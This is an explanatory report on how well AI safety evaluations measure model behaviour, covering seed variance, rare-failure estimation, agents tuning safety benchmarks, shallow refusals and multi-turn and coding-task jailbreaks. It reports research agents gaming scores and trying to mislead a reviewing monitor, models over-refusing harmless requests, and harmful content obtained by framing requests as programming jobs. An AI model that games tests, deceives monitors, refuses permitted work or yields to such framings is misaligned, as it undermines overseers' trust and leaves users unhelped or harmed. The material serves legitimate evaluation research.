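Even a perfect test measures only the checkpoint it was run on. A number called the random seed controls the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained each of their models five times, changing only the seed. They started from Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B and trained on ordinary instructions with safety-related questions removed.

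Fraser and colleagues then measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. The largest difference between seeds was in a Llama model, which fulfilled 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Some of this gap is probably noise in the test. If five identical models each had a 78% chance of fulfilling each of 440 independent requests, their highest and lowest scores would typically be about 5 points apart. This gap was also the largest of many comparisons, so chance may have inflated it. But scores still varied with the seed when the researchers removed the randomness from the answers.

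That experiment shows how much safety can vary when developers fine-tune for other purposes. Safety training might give more consistent results, but a developer who repeats a successful run, perhaps to add new data, still can't assume that the new model will meet the target. Training with several seeds and releasing the best-scoring model also raises the same problem as choosing among checkpoints.

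### Failures too rare for any affordable test

For some targets, no ordinary test is large enough. Confirming the previous section's hypothetical limit for weapons, one dangerous answer per million requests, would take about 3 million prompts without a violation. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that when a test finds no harmful answers, the lower bound of a Clopper–Pearson interval is zero, so the result can't distinguish a very rare failure from one that never happens.

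Rare failures do occur in models that look safe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT to five safety-trained models. They first took each model's single most predictable answer, then sampled 10,000 answers to every request. This is the share of requests that drew a harmful answer:

| Model | In one answer | At least once in 10,000 |
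|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column may be too high, because the judge could make a mistake on any of the 10,000 answers to each request. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even for a model that never gave a harmful one. The much lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo-3 suggest that the judge makes mistakes less often than that on those two models, but they don't show how often it makes them on the other models.

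Sampling this much is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to create a version that gives harmful answers more often, sampled from that version, and corrected for the difference:

estimate = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under the real model ÷ probability under the altered model]

Suppose the real model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model gives it half the time. In 500 samples from the altered model, the answer appears about 250 times. Each appearance counts as 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the real model, the developer would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

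Angell and colleagues' estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using a tenth to a twentieth as many. The comparison is less reliable for the rarest failures, because the estimates from ordinary samples were also noisy and the comparison left out requests whose ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. The method requires access to the model's weights and still depends on a judge. If the altered model doesn't produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the real one, a limited sample will probably miss some of the risk.

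Developers also learn little about similar requests from a precise estimate for one request. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. Developers therefore have to consider the whole range of requests people might send.

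Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict that range from a small test. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model will show the unwanted behaviour, even if it didn't do so in any single answer. They take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and extrapolate to the worst query in a much larger set. The forecast relies on a pattern from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maximums: each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log(p) by roughly the same factor, where p is the probability for the worst query. With invented numbers and a factor of 0.75, this gives:

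| Queries | −log₁₀(p) | Probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models and their base models, with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some must have been badly wrong. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

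Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. A smaller test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. In that test, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the worst query's probability would exceed 50%. Importance sampling could reduce the computation such tests need, and Angell and colleagues present their method as a complement to forecasting.

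Jones and colleagues simulated deployments up to about a thousand times the size of their tests. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking this would cost too much. The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. Developers can come closer to meeting this assumption by drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but attackers can change their queries once they see how the model responds.

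## When a model is tuned hard on safety benchmarks, does its behaviour improve?

With enough prompts, a developer can measure a model's violation rate on one kind of test quite precisely. But if the developer has spent days training it to do better on that test, the score may be a poor guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise one training method after another to raise the safety scores of open models. They then tested the trained models in ways the agents had not optimised for. Behaviour improved when the agents worked on several benchmarks at once, but when they worked on only one, the gains mostly failed to carry over to other benchmarks.

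### How the agents worked

Chen and colleagues studied ten alignment failures, which are ways a model's behaviour can depart from what its developers intended. For each one they chose a small target model that did badly on it:

| Failure | Unwanted behaviour | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request disguised by an attack | Phi-4-mini |
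| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful steps to gain an unneeded advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | Stating under pressure what it otherwise treats as false | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
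| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B |

All of these models had already been instruction-tuned, so the study covers only the later part of turning a base model into a safe one.

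Five agents, each running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel. They repeated these steps:

1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then proposes a training method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before any result exists.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It blocks any method that trains on benchmark data or on answers from a stronger model.
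4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result on a leaderboard that all five agents can read.

The search ended after 48 hours or when the scores levelled off. Chen and colleagues set no target threshold, so the agents aimed for the highest score they could get. The agents tried roughly 150 scored methods for each failure, while the research groups described earlier ran between 3 and 15 rounds.

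The score for each failure came from three to five safety benchmarks. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks and the target model's starting scores, but never saw the test questions. A hidden benchmark tested the same failure in a different setting. For prompt injection, for example, it required the model to use tools. Three more benchmarks tested general knowledge, school maths and the ability to follow instructions, and a method was disqualified if the model did significantly worse on any of them.

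### Share of headroom closed

Benchmarks start from different scores, so Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved:

share of headroom closed = (new score − starting score) ÷ (perfect score − starting score)

If a model's score rises from 0.40 to 0.70 out of 1, it has gained 0.30 of a possible 0.60, which is half of the headroom. The share is negative if the score falls.

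The total score was the geometric mean of the shares of headroom closed on each benchmark, which is the nth root of the product of the n shares. A method that failed to improve on just one benchmark therefore got a total of zero. Suppose one method closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0 of the headroom on three benchmarks, and another closes 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The first has the higher ordinary average, 0.6 compared with 0.5, but its geometric mean is 0. The second scores higher because its geometric mean is the cube root of 0.12, or about 0.49.

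The weakest benchmark therefore has a large effect on the total. The best sycophancy method closed 67.7% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, but its total was only 26.4%, which implies that it closed about 8% on the third.

The share of headroom closed can't be compared directly with a target violation rate, because the remaining failure rate depends on where the model started. Closing 80% of the headroom leaves a failure rate of 10% if the model started at 50%, and 2% if it started at 10%. A developer with a fixed target still needs the raw scores.

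### Gains beyond the scored benchmarks

The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. According to Anthropic, the best methods achieved 26% of the possible improvement for sycophancy, 96% for reward hacking, and amounts in between for the other eight.

The gains also appeared on the hidden benchmarks, where the top method on the leaderboard beat the agents' starting model for all ten failures. If training had no effect there and each result was equally likely to improve or worsen, all ten would improve about once in a thousand times.

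Some hidden benchmarks resembled the scored ones more than others did. For power seeking, the hidden and scored benchmarks both came partly from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games, but used different games. For privacy, the hidden benchmark was the part of PrivaCI-Bench about European data protection law, and another part was among the scored benchmarks.

The audits used more varied situations. They were run with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents a scenario and talks to the model being tested. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, with 10 the most harmful. Chen and colleagues ran conversations of one, three and five turns, and the trained models were safer for almost every type of failure and conversation length.

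Of the leading methods, they audited the one with the best score on the hidden benchmark, so that benchmark served as a development test for the choice. They did not use the audit to choose anything, which makes it a cleaner test than the hidden benchmark.

Finally, they used the same methods to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and again found gains on the hidden benchmarks and in the audits. These models were still small by commercial standards. For deception, the larger model had about 9 billion parameters, compared with about 2 billion for the smaller one.

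### Better ideas or more attempts?

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to propose training methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, it closed 82% of the headroom, while the methods of six human researchers closed 20% on average.

The agents' advantage probably came largely from being able to try variations, and it doesn't show that they had better ideas. The human researchers could not see their results and revise their methods, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. For deception, the best human idea and the winning method also had the same core. Both trained the model to give the answer it would give without pressure, using its own answers as examples.

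Another experiment tested what those variations contributed. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues limited the agents to supervised fine-tuning, as in the six-step loop, and compared the results with those of the unrestricted search:

| What the agents could use | Most headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
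| The same, plus training to match a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

In the third row, the model learns to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself assigns to each word, which gives it more information than a single example answer. This raised the limit on improvement much more than control over the data did. If this holds more widely, a developer whose rounds only add new examples may stop making progress well before reaching the target. But the researchers did only one run of each kind, on one failure, and did not repeat the hidden test or the audit for the restricted runs.

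### Tuning on a single benchmark

To test whether the number of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with only one benchmark in the score. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on the benchmark it was tuned for. On two others, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, making the model worse on the first and barely changing the second. With all three benchmarks in the score, the method would have scored zero.

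The next experiment was a larger version with jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents worked on Phi-4-mini, and each team was scored on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT.

Almost none of the improvement on the tuned scores carried over to others. Chen and colleagues measured each team's winning method on three scores it had not been tuned for. For all three teams, the average change was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

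According to *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a version of the study on Anthropic's research blog, only two of the three scores in this average measured resistance to attacks. The other measured how many harmless requests the model answered, so a method that made the model safer but less helpful could average out to roughly no change.

That can't fully explain the result, however. For each winning team, one of the three scores rose and two fell, so the model must have become less resistant on at least one of the two attack benchmarks it hadn't been tuned for.

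### Where the gains level off

With several benchmarks, a higher score did go with safer behaviour in the audits, but only up to a point. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues ranked the methods that had passed the capability check and scored above zero. They then audited four from different places in the ranking, with 100 three-turn conversations each. These are the average harm ratings, where lower is safer:

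| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agents' training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, a middling method produced a 6.2-point improvement, compared with 6.6 points for the top-ranked method. On deception, it did as well as the top-ranked method. The lowest-ranked deception method made the model worse than before training, even though the model's benchmark score improved slightly.

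The deception ratings are too noisy to show exactly what happens near the top. The winner's rating was 0.23 points worse than the middling method's, but each rating has a margin of error of about 0.6, so the winner could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 points safer to more than a full point less safe. One would expect safety to level off near the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve, but four methods per failure are too few to tell whether true safety would eventually fall.

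Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations, and each would call for a different response. The models may have learned all they can from the benchmarks, in which case a developer needs new ones. The target models may be too small, or 30 minutes of training too short, to produce much safer behaviour. Or the gains may continue but shrink steadily, so that each further improvement in the audit requires a larger increase in the benchmark score. In that case, continuing might still be worthwhile.

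Until someone finds out which of these explanations is right, a developer could audit checkpoints during fine-tuning as well as at the end. If the audit rating has stopped improving, more training on the same benchmarks may raise only the benchmark score.

### Do several benchmarks prevent overfitting?

Chen and colleagues argue that a method must genuinely change the model's behaviour to improve scores on several benchmarks with different sources and framings. They recommend using as many benchmarks as possible.

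The jailbreak experiments provide the closest comparison. In the main study, the agents worked on HarmBench and two sets of attacks from JailbreakBench, and the winning method improved the hidden score on StrongREJECT. When a team worked on HarmBench or JailbreakBench alone, the gains on other tests averaged out to almost nothing. This is reasonable evidence that one benchmark is too few, but it doesn't show how many are enough, because the researchers didn't run the same search with two, three and five. They also report no audits of the single-benchmark winners, so the comparison relies on scores from other benchmarks.

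The variety of benchmarks may also matter more than their number. All three scored benchmarks for deception were parts of MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The winning method still carried over to a separate hidden benchmark and to the audits, perhaps because MASK's parts cover different situations.

Using several benchmarks did not clearly remove metric overfitting either. On deception, methods in the upper half of the ranking scored higher on the benchmarks than the middling method, but the top-ranked method was no safer than the middling one in the audit. If that result is typical, using several benchmarks only delayed the point at which the score stopped tracking behaviour.

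The hidden tests also measured a limited kind of generalisation. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose hidden benchmarks that tested the same cause of failure as the scored ones. For example, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate problems, and they tested only the first. Their results support the claim that a fix can work in new situations, but not that it will prevent other forms of dishonesty.

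### What the capability check allowed

The winning methods made the model less capable, but the capability check was too weak to detect the loss. The check rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score was entirely below the interval for the original model. With 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, the score could fall by roughly 11 to 13 percentage points before the check rejected the method.

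Scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods. They fell by between 9.5 and 12.0 points with the methods for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. The reward hacking method also lowered the school maths score by 10 points. Any one of these drops could be partly noise, but it is very unlikely that all ten instruction-following scores fell by chance.

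In its summary of the study, Anthropic says the fixes improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities", a stronger claim than these figures support. Chen and colleagues say more cautiously that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged. They also note that it covered only three kinds of ability, so the methods may have harmed others.

Part of the problem is that the agents got a higher rank for a safer model and lost nothing for making it less capable, as long as the loss stayed within the allowance. A developer could test the model on four times as many questions, which would roughly halve the smallest drop in capability the check can detect. They could also subtract any measured loss of capability from the safety score to give the agents a reason to avoid it.

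### Ten failures at once

A method that fixes one failure can make another worse, and the main searches would not have detected this. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two more searches in which the agents had to reduce ten kinds of harm at once. They used larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and gave twelve agents a week on each. This time they scored each trained model with Petri, using 548 conversations per model.

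The average harm rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger one. All ten kinds of harm decreased in both, so the agents didn't have to trade one kind of safety for another.

The limit on over-refusal constrained the search. Of the 73 rejected versions of the smaller model, 69 refused too many harmless requests, which is an easy way to raise a safety score. As with the capability check, the winning versions of both models passed this one only narrowly, and both scored slightly worse on over-refusal than the original models.

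The larger model's best version appeared 80 hours before the search ended, and none of the 112 later versions was better. Nghiem and colleagues' suggested stopping rule could have saved up to about three days of computing. Even the best version, however, still had an average harm rating of 4.30.

### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

The same approach produced a model that nearly matched a commercial one on one measure. Chen and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had already received some supervised safety training, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The agents could create training data but could not change the training method.

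More than 50 datasets were tried in about 60 hours. Fine-tuning on the best one, which contained about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's Petri score and a perfect score. The released version of Claude Opus 4.8 closed 72% of that gap.

The two figures are less comparable than they look because the agents optimised for this audit, and the 65% is the best result from more than 50 attempts. In the main study, the Petri results were convincing evidence because nobody had used Petri to guide training or choose a method. Here it was used for both, and the researchers report no separate test.

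Anthropic describes the winning data as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That comparison also depends on whether the audit covers what the production procedure is meant to do. Chen and colleagues measured ten failures, and they caution that the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. Anthropic gives political bias as an example of what the study left out.

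A production model may also go through much more training after a fix like this. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of their gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Agents that tried to cheat

Some of the agents tried to raise their scores without improving the model. After each search, a monitor read the full record of the agents' actions and written reasoning. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4%, for cheating.

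In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case random variation gave it a higher score, which is the same problem as rerunning a safety test until the model passes. In the other cases, the agent either used training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to mislead the monitor that reviewed proposals. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it repeated a method that already worked. None of the flagged methods was among those the researchers reported as their results.

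The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to mention such attempts in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a future agent might. They consider safety benchmarks relatively safe to automate because a fixed test determines whether a method works, and they contrast this with the harder-to-check research that Bowkis and colleagues warn about.

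Even without cheating, the winning score is probably too high, because selecting the highest score favours lucky results, as it does when a developer picks the best of many checkpoints. The benchmarks also averaged only about 200 questions each, which increases the effect of chance. The hidden benchmark and the audit are therefore better guides to the size of the improvement.

### A method that did not work in production

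An earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, shows what can happen when a method moves from small models to a commercial one. In it, nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a different problem. They had to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, which stood in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

The measure resembles the share of headroom closed. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. When the task was to choose the better of two chat responses, two researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

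Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports mixed results on new kinds of task. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. Another scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse on code, where the method relied on an ability that the strong model lacked.

The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's post calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78, so nobody appears to have tried the 0.97 method in production. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of reading Claude Sonnet 4's preferences between answers was too crude. They ran only one trial of one method, so it is hard to tell whether the method or the way they applied it was at fault.

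The study also shows how a hidden test can miss a shortcut. In the maths task, the model had to judge whether solutions were correct. One agent discovered that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could score well without using the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues found that such tricks also worked on their test with harder problems, because those problems had the same pattern. They recommend using several datasets during the search and entirely new ones for the final test.

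The August study used several benchmarks and added new audits, and its methods carried over better. But its tasks were also different, so the better design may not be the reason. In its production experiment, the agents worked directly on Claude Opus 4.8, which avoided the step that had failed before. Neither study shows that a method found on a small model improves a commercial one, so a developer who borrows such a method has to measure its effect again.

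## How can a model pass without having become safer?

When Chen and colleagues' agents tuned a model on a single jailbreak benchmark, its score rose on that benchmark but hardly on any others. This is metric overfitting, but the scores don't show what the model learned instead. It may have started refusing more requests of every kind, changed only how its answers begin, or picked up the style of the test prompts. The test can also be too narrow if it covers only chat, ends after one message or mostly measures general ability. Separately, a model may behave well because it recognises the test. A developer needs a different check for each of these problems.

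### Refusing more of everything

A model can give fewer harmful answers without getting better at recognising harmful requests. If a model breaks the policy on 20% of harmful prompts and then learns to refuse three-quarters of all requests at random, its violation rate falls to 5%. Safety training can push a model toward indiscriminate refusal because a refusal almost never counts as a violation.

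XSTest, the benchmark on which the Phi-3 models refused many safe prompts, can reveal when a model refuses prompts because they contain alarming words. Its safe prompts fall into ten categories, such as definitions and historical events. For example, a question about who shot a president mentions violence but is safe to answer. A model that reacts to alarming words will refuse it along with the unsafe prompts.

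Phi-3-mini and Llama 3 8B Instruct refused similar shares of the unsafe prompts (75.0% and 81.5%). But Phi-3-mini also wrongly refused 23.2% of the safe prompts, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, so some of its correct refusals were probably reactions to wording too.

Microsoft also tested its older Phi-2, which refused only 1.5% of the unsafe prompts and 0.4% of the safe ones. Phi-3-mini is much more cautious, but a good part of that added caution consists of refusing safe prompts. The two models differ in more than their safety training, so we can't measure the effect of that training exactly from this comparison.

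The Phi-3 and Llama 3 figures date from 2024, but the shortcut still exists. In 2026, when Chen and colleagues' agents worked on ten kinds of harm at once, it accounted for nearly all the rejected versions of the smaller model.

Refusing to answer can be unsafe. Anthropic's recommendations in *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) define a safety test as one that measures whether a response makes harm more or less likely. A model that refuses to discuss suicide could get a perfect score for refusals while leaving someone in danger without help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as saying, "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure."

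XSTest would not detect this failure, because its prompts are either harmless or ones a model should refuse, and a message from someone in crisis is neither. The judge has to grade what the answer does for the person. In written guidance, Anthropic suggests splitting such a judgement into several parts, each marked pass or fail. For a message about self-harm, one part could check whether the answer withholds dangerous details, and another whether it directs the person to human help. A flat refusal would pass the first part but fail the second.

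### Changing only the opening words

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. An answer that opens with "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal. Safety training could therefore reach a low violation rate by changing the first few tokens and leaving almost everything else as in the base model.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested how far this shortcut can go. They used HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. They took two base models with no safety training and supplied the first words of a refusal, leaving the model to write the rest. These are the shares of harmful answers:

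| Supplied opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The Gemma base model, when given the longest of these openings, produced a lower rate of harmful answers than the 2.1% that Google's safety-trained version produced without one. The experiment did not teach the base models anything about harm.

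Qi and colleagues then looked for signs that real safety training works the same way. The chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its answers to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers also gave each chat model and its base model the same harmful answers and compared the probabilities the two models gave to each next token. These differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were nearly the same as the base model's.

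Suppose a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time and otherwise continues like a base model, which gives a harmful answer 70% of the time. Its violation rate is 0.02 × 0.70, or 1.4%, which would meet a 2% target. If a change in the prompt or settings made it open with a refusal only 50% of the time, the violation rate would rise to 35%. In the experiments, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% once the opening was no longer a refusal.

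Qi and colleagues blame the training data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers written by people, and people don't naturally write an answer that starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the scorer grades only what the model itself writes. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to correct what would come after one.

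An ordinary test has the same limitation, because it too covers only answers that begin with a refusal. A developer who has both the base model and the tuned one can compare them token by token, as Qi and colleagues did. The developer can also check whether the model can still return to a refusal after starting a harmful answer. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples of this kind of recovery, the effect of safety training extended further into the answer, and the model often became more resistant to attacks.

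These measurements come from Llama-2 and Gemma models that are now more than two years old. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues for that. Newer models provide some indirect evidence. In Angell and colleagues' tests, Phi-4 and Olmo-3 refused nearly every harmful request when they answered each one once, but some requests drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. Shallow training would produce this pattern, since an unlucky opening could be enough to lead to a harmful answer. Other weaknesses would also produce it, such as requests that the model only narrowly classifies as harmful.

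A change near the start of an answer may also not be bad in itself. *ShallowDefend* deliberately keeps the change early but replaces the stock refusal with a short assessment of the request and an explicit decision, which controls the rest of the answer. In the resulting model, the difference from the untrained version is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision and then fades. If that decision is reliable, the rest of the answer may not need to change much. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, which could alter where safety training has its effect. Finding out would require repeating the token-by-token comparison on those models.

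### Learning the form of the test prompts

Safety training uses a limited range of prompts, while pretraining covers almost every kind of text. A model may therefore be able to carry out a harmful request in a form that safety training didn't cover, without having learned to refuse it in that form. Researchers call this mismatched generalisation.

Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, compared familiar test prompts with newly generated ones that did not start from any existing list. They put both to eight large models, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge. The results for four of the models, on two well-known collections and the larger of the new ones, were:

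| Model | StrongREJECT | BeaverTails | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 3.1% | 77.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0% | 0.8% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.5% | 6.9% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.9% | 3.4% | 77.2% |

GPT-4o would meet a 5% target on either of the familiar collections but miss it by more than 70 percentage points on the new prompts.

The gap overstates the problem because a filter trained on attacks against six smaller models had selected the new prompts that were predicted to succeed. The familiar prompts were not filtered this way. Such filtering also favours prompts whose answers the judge wrongly marks as unsafe. Some of the familiar prompts may be easy for any model to refuse, since they ask for something harmful in plain terms. Diao and colleagues suggest this, though they also mention that old public prompts may have entered the models' training data.

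They also recorded how often each model identified a prompt as risky, which helps to separate two kinds of failure. Of the new prompts in the table, GPT-4o identified 90.4% as risky but gave unsafe answers to 77.7%. At least 68% must therefore be in both groups, so GPT-4o usually seems to have been able to recognise the risk and answered anyway. That fits mismatched generalisation well, since its habit of refusing did not extend to these prompts. Llama 3.1 70B identified only 37.2% as risky, so at least 46% of its unsafe answers were to prompts it had not identified as risky. More examples of refusals might help GPT-4o, but Llama would first have to get better at identifying risky prompts.

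The effect of an attack's format varies by model. One older set of attacks in an unusual format succeeded 87% of the time against DeepSeek's V2 chat model and 2% of the time against Llama 3 70B. A developer who used that set to test only a Llama model could conclude that the format was harmless.

A developer can detect this failure by holding out a whole style of prompt instead of a random sample. If the developer collects 1,000 prompts in five styles and sets aside 200 at random, the held-out test contains the same five styles as the training set. If the developer instead sets aside all 200 prompts in one style, the test shows whether safety carries over to a style the model has never trained on. The same approach works for languages. The judge should also check that the model understood the request, because a model can fail to engage with a language, as the untuned model did with Hausa.

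All eight models in *AutoRed* date from 2024. Chen and colleagues' single-benchmark experiments in 2026 suggest the same conclusion, but they used the small model Phi-4-mini and did not separate the effect of the prompts' style from that of their content.

### Refusing in chat but not at work

An entire task can take a form that safety training didn't cover. Developers increasingly give models tools to read files, write code and run programs, while much safety training still consists of a message and a reply.

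*Your coding agent says no in chat and yes in the code* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test by Abhishek Kumar and Carsten Maple of the Alan Turing Institute. They gave 204 harmful prompts to each of four Anthropic and Google models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The models gave harmful answers to 8 of the 816 direct requests, but when the same content was part of an ordinary-looking programming job, they produced it all 816 times. Two expert reviewers confirmed that the material was specific and usable.

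The violation rate was 1% for direct requests and 100% for the programming job. Access to tools can't fully explain the difference, because some of the direct requests also reached the models through files and coding tasks, and the models refused nearly all of them. Kumar and Maple think the models treated the harmful text as part of an engineering problem. But the programming job also took several exchanges, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the task from that of a longer conversation. It also covers only a deliberate attempt to misuse a single product, so the 100% doesn't estimate the rate in normal use.

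If an agent writes harmful material to a file, a judge that reads only the chat will see polite progress reports and mark the answer as safe. Kumar and Maple recommend inspecting the files an agent writes and monitoring the whole session. A developer's safety metric would have to cover the same material.

Agents can also do harm that nobody asked for, which a test of refusals cannot detect. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists separate tests for its GPT-6.2 models that check whether an agent bypasses an explicit denial, hides a problem that stopped it from finishing a task, takes destructive actions or carries out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI supplements these fixed tests with records from training and real use, and other agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet.

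Testing the whole system also makes the results harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation. A developer who finds a higher violation rate with tools may not know whether the model, the tools or the instructions around them caused it. The developer can at least check whether the rates differ by testing the same harmful goals in chat and in a tool-using task, changing as little else as possible.

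### Stopping after one message

Many safety tests consist of one prompt and one answer. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* lists HarmBench and AILuminate among them. An attacker can keep talking after a refusal, and an ordinary user's questions can gradually become more dangerous over a conversation.

The technology company Cisco tested 15 commercial models both ways in 2026, with 2,006 single prompts for each model and a total of 1,456 longer conversations. Attack success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for conversations. Six of the models show how differently the two tests can turn out:

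| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

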